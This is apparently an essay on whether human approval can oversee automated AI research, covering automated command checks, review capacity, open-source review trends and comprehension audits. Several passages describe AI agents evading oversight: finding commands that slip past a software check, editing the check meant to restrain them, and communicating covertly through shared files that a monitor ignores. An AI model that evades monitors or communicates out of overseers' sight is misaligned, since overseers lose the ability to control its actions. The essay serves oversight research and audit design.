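For single commands, the case for replacing human reviewers with software is strong. An automated check is faster, doesn't tire and, in Anthropic's experiment, caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as people did. Its developers can also fix the weaknesses they find much faster than they could improve every human reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check within two weeks, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the strengthened check caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

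Software can also supplement human code review. The bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai website had all got past the engineers and tests at the time. Anthropic estimated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them, but the estimate doesn't include how many false alarms engineers would have had to deal with.

Some of the other evidence for auto mode's check is weak. In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But Anthropic also reports that only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with no such safeguards, so there were few successful attacks for the check to prevent.

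The more serious doubt is whether the check would stop an AI model that deliberately works around its limits. Anthropic tuned the check to catch misunderstandings and excessive zeal because it had real examples of those. It said at the time that it didn't see models pursuing their own goals in practice, though the check would block a forbidden action whatever the motive. Apollo's attacks came closer to testing for deliberate harm, but an agent that could try thousands of variations might find weaknesses that Apollo didn't.

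If an agent finds a command that reliably gets past the software check, it can use that command in every project until somebody notices. A trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, because reviewers have lapses at different times. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so agents may be working on the check that is supposed to restrain them.

For these reasons, a company could sensibly let software approve most commands but require people to approve any change to that software. People would also make the few large decisions, such as whether to run an expensive experiment. But the tester study provides very little evidence about how well people make those decisions, because judging an experiment is a different skill from recognising a destructive command.

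### Who judges research better

In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, a Claude judge preferred the best model's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a detour, and about 20% of the time when the researcher's step was strong. Anthropic reports that its best model five months earlier was preferred in 51% of the detour cases.

By a rough estimate from these figures, about two-thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be detours for the models' suggestions to win more than half the time overall. Few researchers make that many bad decisions, so the models are more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement, though only if the researcher can tell when to take their advice.

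*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to an approval decision. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The authors kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had strongly preferred one to the other, and estimated that researchers outside that discussion would make the same choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the AI models tested, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. The other models did about as well as guessing.

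The gap between the models and the researchers is smaller than it looks. After *TASTE* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't. One author agreed that it might be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which is less than anyone should spend approving a costly experiment.

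Agreement is also a flawed measure, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. The researchers' preferences served as the right answers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would have scored badly too.

The disagreement among the researchers may be the most important result for anyone designing an approval step. Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise this rate. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, and rose further when the scores were far apart. If one person decides whether to approve an experiment, the decision may depend mostly on who that person is.

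In other tests, people judged research better than AI did, or AI at least did poorly. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents read a recent paper on language processing, proposed five cheap experiments, predicted the results and chose the best one. Their predictions were more accurate than a simple base rate, but *rTaste* found no evidence that the experiment they chose was better than the first one they wrote down. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, most of all on their chance of success. The gap was smallest in presentation, so reviewers shouldn't assume that a well-written plan is a good one.

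In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a model with top benchmark scores can decide whether an AI agent's experiment should go ahead.

People probably still judge research better than AI does, but not reliably enough for one person's approval to be much of a safeguard. A company could have two researchers assess a proposed experiment separately, then discuss it, and go ahead only if both are strongly confident. It would still need to test whether they catch dangerous proposals, because the researchers in TASTE were choosing the better research idea, and an excellent experiment can also give an agent access it should never have.

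## What happens to review when AI output outgrows the reviewers

Two careful assessments of every experiment would take twice as much of the reviewers' time, and AI companies can add agents much faster than they can hire people because agents need only computing power. Agents also work around the clock, so at some point they produce more than even good reviewers can read.

### How much people can review

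Review coverage is the share of all actions that a person reviews at all. A company can estimate it by dividing the time its reviewers have by the time they would need:

coverage = (reviewers × minutes each has) ÷ (actions × minutes per review)

If the result is more than one, the reviewers have time to spare and coverage is 100%.

Suppose 500 people at an AI company each spend 120 minutes a day on review, and each review takes 10 minutes. Together they can review 6,000 items a day. If agents produce 40,000 items a day, the reviewers can check 15% of them. If they block only 13.6% of the dangerous actions they see, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they stop about 2% of all dangerous actions.

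This assumes the items people review are chosen at random. If software ranked the items by risk and put 80% of the dangerous ones among the 6,000 that people see, the same reviewers would stop about 11% of the dangerous items. Better reviewers would help too, but with random selection even perfect reviewers would stop only 15%.

Under a strict human approval requirement, the other 34,000 items have to wait for review, and one day's leftovers would take the reviewers almost six more days to clear. The company could slow its agents down, shorten the list of actions that need approval, or let reviewers skim. Skimming would give them 90 seconds per item, and outsiders would find it hard to detect because every item would still have a person's approval.

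Time for review already seems tight. OpenAI's ratio is 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, if every researcher spent two hours a day on review, they would have just under five minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimated how far AI output could exceed what people can read. Ten thousand agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, would write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would read about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's computing power, the share falls to about one millionth within four years.

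The estimate overstates the problem in one way, because nobody needs to read every token. A manager doesn't read every note an employee makes, and much of what agents write is rough work. But someone still has to choose the one part in ten thousand that people should see. Lermen expects that other AI systems would have to do this, and points out that alignment researchers are still trying to build a trustworthy AI overseer.

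### How review limits speed

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, including 10 days of review. If AI does everything except the review ten times faster, the other 90 days shrink to 9 and the project takes 19 days, so it goes about five times faster. If AI is a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. It can never take less than 10, so it can never go more than ten times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law:

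speedup = 1 ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *k*)

Here *r* is the share of the original time that goes on review, and *k* is how many times faster AI makes the rest.

| Review's share of the original time | AI 2 times faster | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |

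Review slows a project only slightly while AI is only a little faster than people. If review originally takes 10% of a project's time and AI doubles the speed of everything else, the project goes 1.8 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Other limits, such as computing power, may matter more at this stage. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that AI would have to speed up researchers' labour about fivefold to double overall progress. An AI company could therefore adopt an approval requirement now without losing much speed, but it would have more reason to drop the requirement with every better model.

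The limit of ten holds only if review takes as long as it used to. If agents write three times as much code for the same project, review will take longer and the limit will fall. Tools that help reviewers understand the code faster would raise it. The limit also applies only to how long one project takes. A company could run 50 projects side by side until its reviewers ran out of hours, which would bring back the problem of coverage.

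### Delay as a purpose and as a cost

Some people who worry about recursive self-improvement want the delay from human review for its own sake. Lermen argues that when AI improves AI research, each advance speeds up the next, so the period between human-level and far superhuman systems could be very short. Researchers would then have little time to study one system and apply what they learned to its successor. A fixed period of human review sets a minimum time between generations. If every new generation of models needs ten days of review before it can help build the next, there can be at most 36 generations a year.

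This benefit survives the poor results of Anthropic's experiment, provided that reviewers really take the ten days.

Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the signatories of a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned of a "real risk" that AI capabilities would advance faster than people could understand or control them. Import AI, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reproduced the statement.

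Delay would also help people outside the companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that society already takes years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that this may not speed up just because AI does. Workers may lose their jobs faster than they can retrain, and governments in a hurry may pass rules that are too broad or that nobody can enforce. However, they add that faster progress could also push governments to act sooner.

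If an approval requirement slows safety research as much as everything else, companies may build the same dangerous systems a year later and be no better prepared. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, in which case the delay would postpone the solution too. Lermen thinks automation will favour capabilities over alignment, because a company can easily score a model's coding but has no comparable score for whether the model is deceptive. If so, slowing automated research would set back alignment less than capabilities. Lermen's view seems more likely than the hopeful one, at least while people can't tell whether an AI system's alignment research is any good.

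Competition is the main reason to see the delay as fatal. According to The Information, many researchers believe that once one company automates AI research, the others will find it very hard to catch up. In the example above, where AI is a hundred times faster, the company with human review needs 10.9 days for its project, while a rival that also lets AI do the reviewing needs one day. If the rival is also less careful, the approval requirement has made matters worse.

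Anthropic has used a version of this argument. According to The State of AI, the company declined to commit to stopping development on its own, reasoning that this would mostly change which company leads. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has instead called for the option of a global pause that outsiders can verify.

Competition also undermines the case for delay. If one company waits while four others carry on, the most capable AI arrives at almost the same time, so the world gains almost nothing. People who want the delay therefore have as much reason to want a rule for every leading company as people who fear falling behind. A company can still do some review on its own, especially if it is ahead, since at current speeds 10% review would slow it only a little. Rivals' refusal to do the same is a good reason not to wait months alone, but a poor reason to skip a few days of review on each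 large training run.

A rule that covers only some of a company's work may not slow the company down. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking skills. In the following week, computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Computing power for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. This could still be an improvement if the other models were less dangerous. But an approval requirement meant to slow the company down would have to apply to all automated research, or researchers would use the computers for work it didn't cover.

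### Evidence from open-source projects

Under pressure, reviewers might skip items or skim them. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of both in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects on GitHub. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. The study covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests (accepted code changes) a quarter.

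Bodkin and colleagues counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation. They identified AI use from traces such as the labels that some coding tools add. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such traces. The share that used AI is probably much higher, because many tools leave no traces.

Among 337 regular contributors, median code output rose by 183%, from about 6,300 lines a quarter in early 2024 to 17,700 in spring 2026. Contributors with no detected AI use also more than doubled their output. Many of them were probably using AI undetected, but the study can't separate that from other causes.

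Even so, most code written by people got a review. The review rate for changes without detected AI use was about 77% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by their number of contributors, so a few very busy projects may account for it.

Human review declined mainly among bulk accounts, the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Part of this drop comes from newer projects entering the data. Among the 332 projects active throughout, the rate in June was 44%. The study defined bulk accounts by volume alone, so some may not use AI.

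Bulk accounts still affect overall coverage because their share of merged changes tripled, from 5% to 15%. Coverage across all groups, calculated from the study's monthly counts, fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026, and almost all of the fall came from bulk accounts. A company could therefore report a steady review rate for its engineers' own changes while automated accounts add more and more code that nobody reviews.

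Reviewers also seem to be skimming. In early 2024, they left about four comments per thousand lines of code reviewed. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 1.8 for changes without detected AI use and 1.4 for AI-assisted changes.

The decline in review comments looks smaller when measured per change. The study's totals work out at roughly 1.5 comments per reviewed change in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, a drop of about a quarter. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. Reviewers seem to have commented on each change nearly as much as before, but the changes were much larger, so more lines went without comment.

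Comments are a crude measure of attention. A reviewer can read every line, find nothing wrong and leave no comment, and about three-quarters of merged changes outside the bulk accounts had no comments on specific lines. An automated reviewer may have caught the obvious mistakes first, or colleagues may have discussed the change in a meeting. A reviewer can also leave five comments about variable names and miss the line that deletes a database. The study's line counts include software-generated files, which few people would read closely. Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as a reason to investigate, not as proof that people have stopped understanding the code.

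AI companies may do better than these projects because they can order their engineers to review every change, and those engineers know the code from working on it every day. They may do worse if AI writes more of their code. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, while only 17% of pull requests in the public projects had traces of AI. If a company's code comes mostly from large numbers of agents, the bulk accounts may be the better comparison.

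### What AI companies say about their own review

Anthropic expects its engineers to switch from writing code to reviewing Claude's code once it is as good as theirs. It predicts that if they can't keep up, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". This may happen soon. In June 2026, many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was already about as good as human code, and one employee had not written any code for about five months.

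Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Claude has certainly improved, but the rate could also rise if users stopped looking for mistakes, because a Claude judge counts a session as successful when Claude clearly did the task without needing corrections.

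Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in a 2026 statement on AI risk that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work that models do, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A second OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of Astra to read what the first one produced, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are two people's impressions, and OpenAI publishes no figure that would confirm or refute them.

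Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the company's engineers approve its AI-generated code, but his statement doesn't specify how long they spend reviewing it first.

Less formal review may be disappearing too. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for getting technical help from other teams, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI presents this as evidence that agents are good at solving such problems, which is probably right. But a colleague who helps fix an experiment also sees what it does, and may ask why anyone is running it. An Anthropic employee made a similar point, calling each small favour asked of Claude instead of a colleague "a lost bid for human collaboration".

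### How to measure whether oversight keeps up

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. They call the difference between how much oversight a company needs and how much it achieves the oversight gap. AI can widen the gap by producing more work to oversee, or by leaving fewer people with hands-on knowledge of the code. It can also narrow the gap, because agents keep detailed logs and can be monitored constantly. Researchers who no longer write code also have more time to check it, though they may use that time to start more agents.

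Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures in March 2026 to find out which effect is stronger. Six of them relate most directly to human approval. The last column gives the closest thing to each that AI companies have published.

| Measure | What a company would record | Closest published information |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight | How often its checks catch an AI system that testers have told to sabotage research | Apollo Research's attacks on Claude Code's automated check, which didn't test human reviewers |
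| AI's role in major decisions | How far AI shaped decisions such as launching a training run, and who checked its advice | OpenAI's statement that people still make these decisions, without data |
| Researchers' time | The share of the day that people spend reviewing AI output | No known figure |
| Defects by level of review | Errors in AI-generated work, who reviewed it, and when someone found the error | Anthropic's estimate that automated review would have caught a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents |
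| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine research, and how serious they were | Anthropic's count of actions that its monitor blocked, and reports on single incidents |
| Permission lists | Which actions AI may take alone and which need a person's approval | Claude Code's default rules for customers, but no known list for a company's own research agents |

A permission list is the most useful of these for judging an approval requirement, because it would show which actions the company considers consequential. It is also among the easiest to produce, since any company that uses agents has already had to decide what they may do and mostly needs to write those decisions down. Chan and colleagues warn that practice may differ from the list, because managers can grant exceptions freely and reviewers can approve without looking. A company should therefore publish the list together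 with the time reviewers spend on review and the defects they miss.

Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed permission list could tell an attacker which systems agents can change without approval, and a count of subversion attempts could damage a company's reputation even if its monitoring worked. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the most sensitive figures only to auditors or governments, and publishing industry-wide totals. Outside checks would also help keep companies honest, because a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much it has automated.

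Even all 14 measures wouldn't directly test whether the people in charge understand what their agents have built. Bodkin and colleagues say no leading AI company publishes a measure of this understanding, and they propose comprehension audits to measure it. They also say neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what level of any published measure would lead it to limit automation. Review coverage would be much easier to publish. Bodkin and colleagues calculated it from outside for more than two thousand public repositories, and an AI company already has the same records for its own code.

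## Checking that the people who approve understand the work

Review coverage counts an approval whether or not the reviewer understood the work. A reviewer who understands little can still notice an absurd budget, so Bodkin and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call approval without understanding meaningless. But such a reviewer can't tell a harmful change to training code from a harmless one, which is mainly what an approval step is for.

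### What relying on AI does to understanding

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). In it, 52 programmers worked on two coding tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and half could also ask an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. They had up to 35 minutes, then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

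The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise only about 1% of the time. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

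The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can work out why code is wrong, a skill reviewers especially need. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Shen and Tamkin think people learned the library partly by fixing those errors themselves.

Some AI users learned a lot, however. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of them into six patterns:

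| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had the AI write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
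| Had the AI debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, it is encouraging that people could let AI write the code and understand it afterwards, because an approver at an AI company could work that way too.

The experiment used a chatbot, while researchers at AI companies increasingly direct agents that edit code directly. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to weaken learning more, and *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) supports that expectation. In that study, 54 computer science students built a website for a version of tic-tac-toe, either with an agent or with a chatbot that left them to write or adapt the code. Students with the agent produced more accurate websites but scored substantially lower on questions about their own code. Among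 the agent users, novices' code was as accurate as experts', though the novices understood it less. So a manager can't infer from good code that the person who submitted it understands it.

The effect isn't limited to programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help also did worse once they lost it, and help that replaced their own reasoning was associated with weaker learning.

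None of this proves that experienced AI researchers are coming to understand their work less. Most of the participants were learning something new, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't show AI eroding learning at scale. Experiments have also rarely tested whether people understand code they produced themselves. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that none of the 95 code comprehension experiments in an earlier survey did. But experience probably offers only partial protection, because someone whose agents rewrite a system every few weeks has to keep learning new code, much as Shen and Tamkin's participants did.

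If people with very different levels of understanding can produce the same output, someone has to test them without AI to tell them apart. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025, gives some support for this. Signs of AI use in a programmer's practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The study's explanation is that qualifying for these contests takes real skill, which screens out people who use AI as a substitute for practice.

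### How much a reviewer has to understand

A reviewer doesn't need to be able to do all the work by hand. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the least understanding a person needs to oversee a task meaningfully while AI does it. The person must be able to find errors in plausible output, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else. Strength in one ability doesn't make up for a lack of another.

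In software, engineers need to know which assumptions the code depends on, how it can fail and why its designers built it that way, but they don't need to remember syntax. An examiner could plant a bug and ask an engineer to diagnose it without AI. Lin and colleagues consider it a sign of failed oversight if, when something breaks, the engineer can only hand the problem back to the AI. OpenAI staff who ask one copy of Astra to read another's output may be uncomfortably close to this.

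Lack of understanding is a different problem from automation bias, because a reviewer can read every word of a proposed experiment and still not know enough to judge it.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse abruptly once understanding falls below the threshold. They reason that AI makes up for people's missing knowledge as long as nothing unusual happens, so nobody notices the loss until a person has to work out what went wrong. More reliable AI could make this worse, because people would get less practice. The mechanism is plausible, but Lin and colleagues present no measurements that locate such a threshold. Understanding might decline steadily instead, in which case any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, but a test would still be worth having, as a driving test is.

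If people in a role can't reach the minimum, Lin and colleagues want the institution to redesign the work, narrow the role or give the responsibility to a team that can handle it. They don't specify who would examine people at an AI company or what would have to stop if someone failed. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits to fill that gap.

### How a comprehension audit works

In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research must show an independent auditor that they understand it. Human experts question them about a sample of their past work, whereas Schulman wanted the AI to quiz the approver before each decision.

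Each audit covers one contribution, which Bodkin and colleagues define as a meaningful unit of research work that someone is accountable for and that changes the company's products or beliefs. It could be a new dataset, or a finished experiment and its conclusions. A contribution can be any size and may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results has to answer for all of it, however much of it AI did.

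Auditors need to see the company's code, experiments and release plans, and Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access that could allow this. Auditors can examine only a limited number of contributions. They may choose one because it is important or new, because they haven't examined that team lately, or because people seem to have stopped reading the work, for example if a team's output triples while its review comments decline. They should also choose some at random, or the company won't be able to track whether understanding is improving.

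The auditors prepare without telling the team. If the records already show that people understood the work, or if the risk is low, the auditors can cancel the audit and explain why in a short report. They can't cancel an audit they selected at random.

The team then gets notice of a meeting, too short for its members to learn what they should already have known. Bodkin and colleagues don't specify the number of days. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the contribution goes on hold as if the team had failed.

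The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. Auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, then follow up on the answers. The team may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or compose answers. Members must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what they understood at the time. At least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but nobody has to know everything.

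That last rule is a problem for human approval requirements, because a team could pass with its engineers answering every question even if the person who approved their work understood none of it. Auditors can require anyone who played a material role to attend. A company that relies on approval steps should make sure the approver always attends and has to answer some questions alone.

The required depth of understanding depends on the subject:

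| Depth | Subjects | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions | Detailed answers, including on trade-offs and ways the work can fail |
| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | Knowledge of the results, where they came from and any anomalies |
| Limited | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than AI researchers in general know |

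Auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas, or gaps that opened because an expert left, and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap is enough for a failure. The team must then stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause the release of anything that depends on it, even for internal use, until auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem.

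The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and can appeal the final version to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team more time to study. The pause stays in force throughout this process. If a unit fails repeatedly, or a failure affects a critical system, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Failures across the company would also require changes to its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which risks trigger which safeguards.

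### An audit of a changed training recipe

Suppose auditors examine the training recipe change described earlier, in which an agent proposed raising the share of tasks that several agents do together from 10% to 20%. A researcher set the goal, an engineer supervised the agents that ran the experiments, and a manager approved the change for the next large training run. The auditors choose this change because it could affect every later model and because agents wrote nearly all of the test code.

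They first ask why the team chose 20%. The researcher explains that the agents tried 15%, 20% and 30%, and the model got worse at tasks it had to do alone at 30%. The manager can also describe this trade-off, so both have given good answers about the design and the decision.

The auditors then ask how the team knows that agents trained this way won't contact one another when they should be working alone. The engineer replies that the team tested this and found no increase in messages. An auditor asks which messages the test counts. The engineer checks the code and finds that it counts only those sent through the official tool. Agents could also leave each other notes in shared files, and nobody in the room had known that the test ignored these.

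The team fails, because this test was its main evidence that the change was safe and nobody understood what it measured. The large training run has to wait. If it has already happened, the company must stop using the resulting model. The team has to find out whether agents left notes, correct the test and explain it at a follow-up meeting. The team doesn't have to explain why practicing cooperation might make a model more inclined to communicate, because nobody in the field could fully explain it.

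If the engineer had known about the shared files and decided that checking them wasn't worth two more days, the team might have passed. In one case that Bodkin and colleagues invented, an engineer discards an odd test result without being able to justify it, but the team still passes because the engineer can explain what happened and what remains unknown. Bodkin and colleagues deliberately separate bad judgement from lost understanding, partly to give people less reason to hide mistakes. But a team can then pass even when its contribution is dangerous, so the approver still has to judge whether the decision was right.

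### How many audits a company needs

Let *p* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. A contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such contributions all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 16 audits fall just short of a 99% chance of finding a failure, and 17 exceed it. Lower failure rates require many more audits:

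| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors choose at random and that one result doesn't affect the odds of the next. Auditors who examined 17 contributions from the same careful team would learn little about the rest of the company. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognised only half, they would need 35 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure at a company with a 25% failure rate.

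A run of passes can also mislead. If 5% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits would all pass 42% of the time. Random audits are a poor way to find a single danger. If a company completes 1,000 contributions a quarter and nobody understands one crucial change, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of including it. They are better at detecting a widespread loss of understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues mainly want them for. For the few decisions that matter most, such as large training runs, a company would do better to audit every one.

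This would not take many people. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 audits would need two full-time auditors for three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. At that rate, 90 audits a quarter would need about eight auditors. An AI company could easily afford them, but it might struggle to find them, because auditors need the same expertise as the researchers they question.

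### Whether passing means much

Nobody fully understands how large neural networks produce their behaviour, so nobody could pass an exam that required it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore don't test researchers on the root causes of model behaviour. That is fair to the researchers, but it leaves out much of the danger. A team could have understood every line of the training tasks that OpenAI blames for its agents' unauthorised communication and still not foreseen the problem. Nuclear operators take exams too, but engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large AI model. Bodkin and colleagues describe their audits as an early warning and a brake, and accept that audits don't make automated research safe.

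Staff might also cram after they receive notice of an audit. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this with the short deadline, unexpected follow-up questions and a search for written evidence of what people knew at the time. If staff instead study all their work throughout the year in case they are audited, the audits have succeeded. Auditors should choose recent work where they can, because an honest researcher who understood an experiment in March may have forgotten enough to explain it badly in June.

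Cheating with AI may be harder to stop than it sounds. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The participants were anonymous workers doing a paid task. Employees who have to answer an auditor aloud would have less opportunity to cheat, but an audit by video call would need similar precautions.

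Bodkin and colleagues also expect that the prospect of an audit will make researchers check AI output more carefully. Mosier and colleagues' mixed results on accountability support this only weakly. An oral exam that can stop a release may be a stronger incentive than the accountability in those experiments, but nobody has tested that.

Even a well-designed comprehension audit is of little use if the auditor is afraid to fail anyone. Auditors may depend on the company for income or access to data, and there are only a few leading AI companies to work for. A manager with a release date to meet could put pressure on an internal auditor. Bodkin and colleagues propose rotating auditors, having a review board oversee them and, best of all, making audits mandatory without letting the company choose its auditor. They acknowledge that the independence of today's evaluators is in doubt because AI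 companies take part voluntarily. Independence matters more for comprehension audits than for advisory reports, because a failed audit could delay a model on which the company has spent heavily.

### Who takes the blame

An audit could also become a way to blame employees for systems they couldn't control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

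One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. The control room had no direct reading of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored earlier trouble with the pipes, but early news coverage mainly blamed human error. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so an accident during the handover looks like the pilot's fault.

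People can reason the same way about approval steps. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on a self-driving car's lane changes by clicking the turn signal. The driver could then be blamed for a manoeuvre they had approved but not planned. An engineer who approves an agent's experiment after reading about it for five minutes is in much the same position.

Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI researchers, unlike many operators, are supposed to understand and control what they build. Under their rules, the team as a whole is responsible, nobody's performance review may suffer, and an executive must make sure the company fixes the problem after a failure. This is a good answer for researchers who decide how to do their own work, but it is less convincing for an engineer whose manager assigns them 200 agents and a deadline. Everyone would also know which team had held up the release,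 even if nobody's performance review suffered.

Lin and colleagues have a better principle for such cases, which ties responsibility to how much a person could actually check and control. If a job leaves no time to understand the work, the people who designed the job should answer for the result. Auditors could apply this by recording how much AI output each person was responsible for and how long they had to review it.

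Such records might even protect employees. Elish contrasts her main cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed the machine, partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are most likely to be blamed just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone knows the cause. If auditors had already reported that nobody could keep up with the agents, the company would find it harder to blame the last person who clicked "approve".

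### Rivals and the missing pilot

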